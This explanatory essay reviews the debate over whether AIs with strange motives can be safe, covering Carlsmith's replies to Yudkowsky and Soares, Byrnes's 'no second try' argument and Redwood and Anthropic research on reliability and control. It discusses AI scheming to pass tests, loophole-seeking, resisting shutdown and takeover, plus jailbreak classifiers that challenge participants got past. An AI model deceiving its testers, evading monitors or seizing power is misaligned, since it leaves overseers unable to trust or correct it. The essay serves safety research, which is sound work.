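In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that an AI can have strange motives and still be safe. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and was not speaking for the company. His reply mainly concerns AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe.

Carlsmith first questions whether the motives will be so strange. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, so training can aim at those concepts directly. Evolution couldn't aim human motives at genetic fitness in the same way, because early humans had no such concept. Carlsmith also argues that if an AI's bad behaviour counts as evidence that alignment (giving AIs safe motives) is hard, good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence that it is easier. Still,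 Carlsmith finds it plausible that powerful AIs will have strange motives, and most of the reply assumes they will.

An AI can behave oddly on some inputs and still behave well on the inputs that matter. For example, altered images can fool an image classifier that works well enough on the pictures people actually give it. Odd behaviour also doesn't have to be catastrophic. An AI in an unfamiliar situation might talk nonsense or stop being useful without trying to seize power. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to every situation, not that those motives will fail catastrophically in the situations it meets.

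Suppose, for illustration, that an AI acts oddly in one decision in 1,000, one odd action in 1,000 is an attempt to gain power, and safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 100 million per decision. Over a million decisions that gives a 1% risk, but over a billion it makes a catastrophe almost certain. Carlsmith's distinctions can greatly reduce the chance per decision, $p$, but they don't remove the problem of a very large number of decisions, $N$.

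Carlsmith also distinguishes an AI that safely follows instructions from a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to run the future without correction. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's values might have to be exactly right, and concludes that developers shouldn't try to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control from people.

A sovereign AI's values are a target to maximise, but an instruction-following AI needs motives that filter its actions. It has to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, much as an honest person refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent five later. Carlsmith compares filtering to picking out photographs of cats, and maximising to creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for picking out photographs, but may produce something bizarre when used to create the image.

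In the nursing example, a filter would be a rule that patients get at least three hours of comfort. If someone mistakenly writes 2.9, the agent provides 2.9 hours of comfort and patients lose six minutes, whereas the 10% error in the weight left them with none.

Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty may still refuse to deceive anyone in the situations it meets, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules for rejecting dangerous actions lead an AI to try to take over.

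Safety can come from an AI's circumstances as well as its motives. If seizing power is difficult and likely to fail, a mild wish for power may not outweigh the AI's other motives. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI could take over with little difficulty or risk. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for weaker systems whose options people can restrict.

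### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

An image classifier only labels the pictures it receives, but an agent with a long-term goal searches through possible plans and may find the rare ones that its own filter misjudges. The $N$ in the repeated-decision formula is then the number of plans the agent considers, which can be enormous even if it acts only once. If the filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million and the agent considers a million different harmful plans before it acts, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one gets through (assuming the filter's mistakes are independent). If breaking the rule helps the agent reach its goal, a harmful plan that gets through may also get the highest score.

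KataGo, for example, lost from positions that were rare in ordinary games, but an opponent that searched for those positions could create them repeatedly.

Carlsmith discusses a version of this problem called the "nearest unblocked neighbour". For example, an AI forbidden to lie may find a way to take control without technically lying. Carlsmith considers this a real problem, even for an AI with human moral ideals. Giving the rule more weight may not solve it. If the weight is too low, the AI's goal will override the rule, but if it is too high, the AI may become so preoccupied with avoiding any chance of a lie that it is useless.

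Carlsmith still thinks that good instructions could rule out the most important dangerous actions, partly because people can identify many of these actions in advance and other AIs could help look for loopholes. An AI might also pursue a long-term goal only because someone instructed it to. If its grasp of instructions broke down in an unfamiliar situation, its pursuit of the goal might break down too, leaving it less useful but not dangerous. Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't help when a slightly wrong rule has to restrain a separate, powerful goal.

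One commenter on the essay doubts that current training would produce such a deep commitment to instructions. The commenter expects the AI to plan around completing tasks, with the rules only layered on top, so that it would treat an order to stop as an obstacle. If so, the nursing example is too optimistic, because its agent applies the rule sincerely and has no reason to look for exceptions.

#### Growing more capable

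A second objection is that the AI people test may differ from the AI that later has the chance to do harm. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to act a certain way while it is "young" gives little evidence of what it will pursue once it matures. As it becomes more capable, it gains options it has never had and may interpret its own rules differently. Both changes create a distribution shift, and they can happen together.

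Carlsmith agrees that jumps in ability are especially frightening, but thinks developers could separate them from jumps in opportunity. They would make the AI more capable only while it had no route to serious harm, test it at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. A hospital can apply this by never updating the pump agent on the same day it adds a new drug. If developers can't fully separate the two, Carlsmith wants each jump to be as small as possible.

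Developers could also keep training the AI on its real tasks after deployment. If they reviewed a random sample of its work, the AI might be unable to tell which tasks they would check, so the unchecked tasks wouldn't be a new kind of situation for it. This reduces the distribution shift but can still reveal problems too late. If an AI misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and reviewers check one task in 100, they will catch the first failure after an average of 100,000 tasks. By then the AI will have misbehaved about 99 other times. That may be acceptable for billing errors, but not for irreversible actions.

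#### Behaving well on purpose

The classifier comparison is weakest when an AI might deceive its testers. A classifier that does well on test photographs isn't trying to win their trust, but an AI with long-term goals might behave well until it has a real chance to pursue those goals. AI safety researchers call this scheming. Carlsmith is very worried about it, and says the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't lessen that worry.

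Bayes' rule shows how scheming spoils the evidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is scheming. A well-behaved AI always passes their test, and a schemer passes 99% of the time because it knows what they want to see. After a pass, the chance that it is scheming falls only from 10% to 9.9%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.099$$

More tests of the same kind barely help if the schemer that passes one would pass them all.

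Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to rule out this kind of deception before they use an AI's good behaviour to predict how it will act in dangerous situations. When writing the essay, Carlsmith had not seen an AI reason that it preferred a world worthless to humans and should deceive them to get it, and found this somewhat encouraging. But the reassurance is limited, because a capable scheming AI would have reason to keep such thoughts out of any reasoning that people read.

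Carlsmith argues that AIs with strange motives could be safe, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with such motives. He urges people to try very hard to avoid doing so, and to use earlier AIs to develop methods that give people more precise control.

### No second try

Steven Byrnes argues that some deployments allow no second try. Researchers can test advanced AIs in safe conditions, but the AIs have to make acceptable decisions the first time they are able to spread around the world and entrench their own power. Byrnes compares this with the Parker Solar Probe, whose instruments had to work the first time they entered the sun's outer atmosphere. One component, built by his former colleagues, worked on its first real attempt.

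Engineers can sometimes manage this because they predict what each sensor should read under heat, vibration or radiation, then compare the predictions with detailed measurements. A mismatch can reveal that their understanding is wrong even if the component still works. Byrnes thinks that advanced AI requires the same depth of understanding, presumably of its motives, and that nobody is close to having it.

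Gradual progress may not be enough when one failure could be catastrophic. Byrnes gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and tests one at a tenth of full power, then at two tenths. The early tests are reassuring, but they don't show whether the full-sized weapon is safe. The comparison is a little unfair to careful testing, since small explosions could help to confirm a physical theory that predicts what the large one will do. But without such a theory, a series of successful tests may still be followed by a failure.

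A mechanism for correcting mistakes can itself fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky describes the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. An AI's off switch has the same weakness if the failure that makes people want to use the switch also disables it.

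Whether a failure is final depends on who is affected. Yudkowsky notes that when NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, the project was over for its team, but humanity could build more probes. Similarly, an agent that caused an explosion at a chemical plant might kill thousands of people in a nearby town. Engineers at other plants could learn from the accident, but the town would not get a second try. A company could apply those lessons at its other plants, but it shouldn't use that to justify a weaker standard for the first one.

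Carlsmith examined the idea in an earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), which focuses on the first point at which AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, and Carlsmith explains that they usually do so by working in similar situations where less is at stake. They can also learn from smaller AI failures, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails.

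Yudkowsky replies that having something to learn from doesn't guarantee learning enough. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but Germany still defeated France in 1940. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, the researcher Sam Marks describes the disagreement as partly quantitative. Marks thinks each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance.

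The same formula applies to these levels. With ten levels and a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 0.5%, the total is about 5%. Marks expects only a limited number of levels before people can hand over to AIs that will manage the problem properly. Another commenter expects AIs to keep building new AIs long after that. If the levels never end, any fixed risk per level makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, but a risk that starts at 1% and halves at each level never adds up to more than 2%.

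### Research on failures that must never happen

In 2021, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes situations. In a low-stakes situation, a few decisions don't matter much, so people care only about average performance over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable damage before anyone can respond.

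The same agent can face both low and high stakes. If the pump agent writes clumsy shift notes, its developers can collect complaints and retrain it next month, but if it sets a fatal rate, retraining comes too late for that patient. Christiano's earlier essay, *Learning with Catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One of its examples is a self-driving car that speeds through a residential area and hits a pedestrian. By that definition, an agent doesn't have to be superintelligent for the stakes to be high.

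In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a separate classifier rejected continuations in which someone got hurt. The injuries were fictional, so the researchers could study the problem safely.

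With a strict threshold, the classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations from 2.4% to about 0.003% on ordinary story prompts. Contractors then searched for injuries the classifier missed, some with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

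That is progress, but it is far from the reliability needed when one failure could be catastrophic. At a failure rate of 0.003%, the chance of at least one injury in 100,000 independent continuations is about 95%. At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor could find around 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The extra training also didn't measurably reduce the failure rate on ordinary prompts. Redwood later wrote that it had hoped to build a system in which it could find no failures, and that it had fallen well short.

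Redwood then put more effort into AI control, which aims to keep an AI from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to. In a 2023 study, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had a strong model write programs and assumed it might deliberately hide a flaw in them. A weaker model that they trusted looked for suspicious code, and people could inspect a limited number of programs. They had the strong model play the attacker to see how often a flaw got through. This approach requires safeguards that are robust against the strong model, even if the model itself isn't robust.

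Others continued to work on filters. In early 2025, Anthropic tested new classifiers on a set of attempts to get dangerous information from a model. It reported that the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight levels. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but they would not meet a standard that requires zero failures.

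Researchers have also looked for better ways to estimate very low failure rates. In a 2025 paper, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny. The highest chance they found rose predictably as they asked more questions, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many. Such a forecast could reveal a danger long before ordinary testing produced a failure. But it assumes that later questions resemble the earlier ones, so it can't settle what an AI would do once it had much greater power or a reason to hide its intentions.

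### The standard, and whether anyone can meet it

Yudkowsky, Soares, Byrnes and Carlsmith all want an unrecoverable catastrophe to be extremely unlikely, and none of them asks that an AI never make a mistake, so much of the dispute isn't about the standard. Carlsmith writes that reliability standards should be "radically higher" for AIs that might destroy the world than for image models. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) doesn't claim that human engineers couldn't solve alignment if they had a hundred years.

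Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about which errors are relevant. He largely accepts their argument for an AI that will run the future without correction, where small errors in what it values may matter enormously. If the AI will instead follow instructions within limits that people can enforce, the relevant errors are those that lead it to break those limits or stop people from correcting it. The standard therefore depends on the AI's role, as it did for an agent that replaces one pilot or both.

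The remaining disagreements are about whether developers can meet the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can keep a superintelligence in the limited role, whatever its developers intend. Carlsmith is more hopeful about weaker systems. Evidence could help settle how well good behaviour carries over to new situations and how far safeguards restrict what an AI can do. Whether an AI is scheming seems harder to settle, because scheming would corrupt much of the evidence on the other questions too.

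A possible catastrophe changes how people should state the tolerance. One breach in ten million hours is a meaningful limit for a pump, because the hospital can count breaches and respond to them. For a failure that nobody could recover from, the limit has to cover the whole period of use, including every copy and later version of the AI. Someone also has to justify the limit before the AI first has the opportunity to cause that failure, since there may be no later record to learn from. If nobody can, the only way left to meet the limit is to not give the AI that opportunity.
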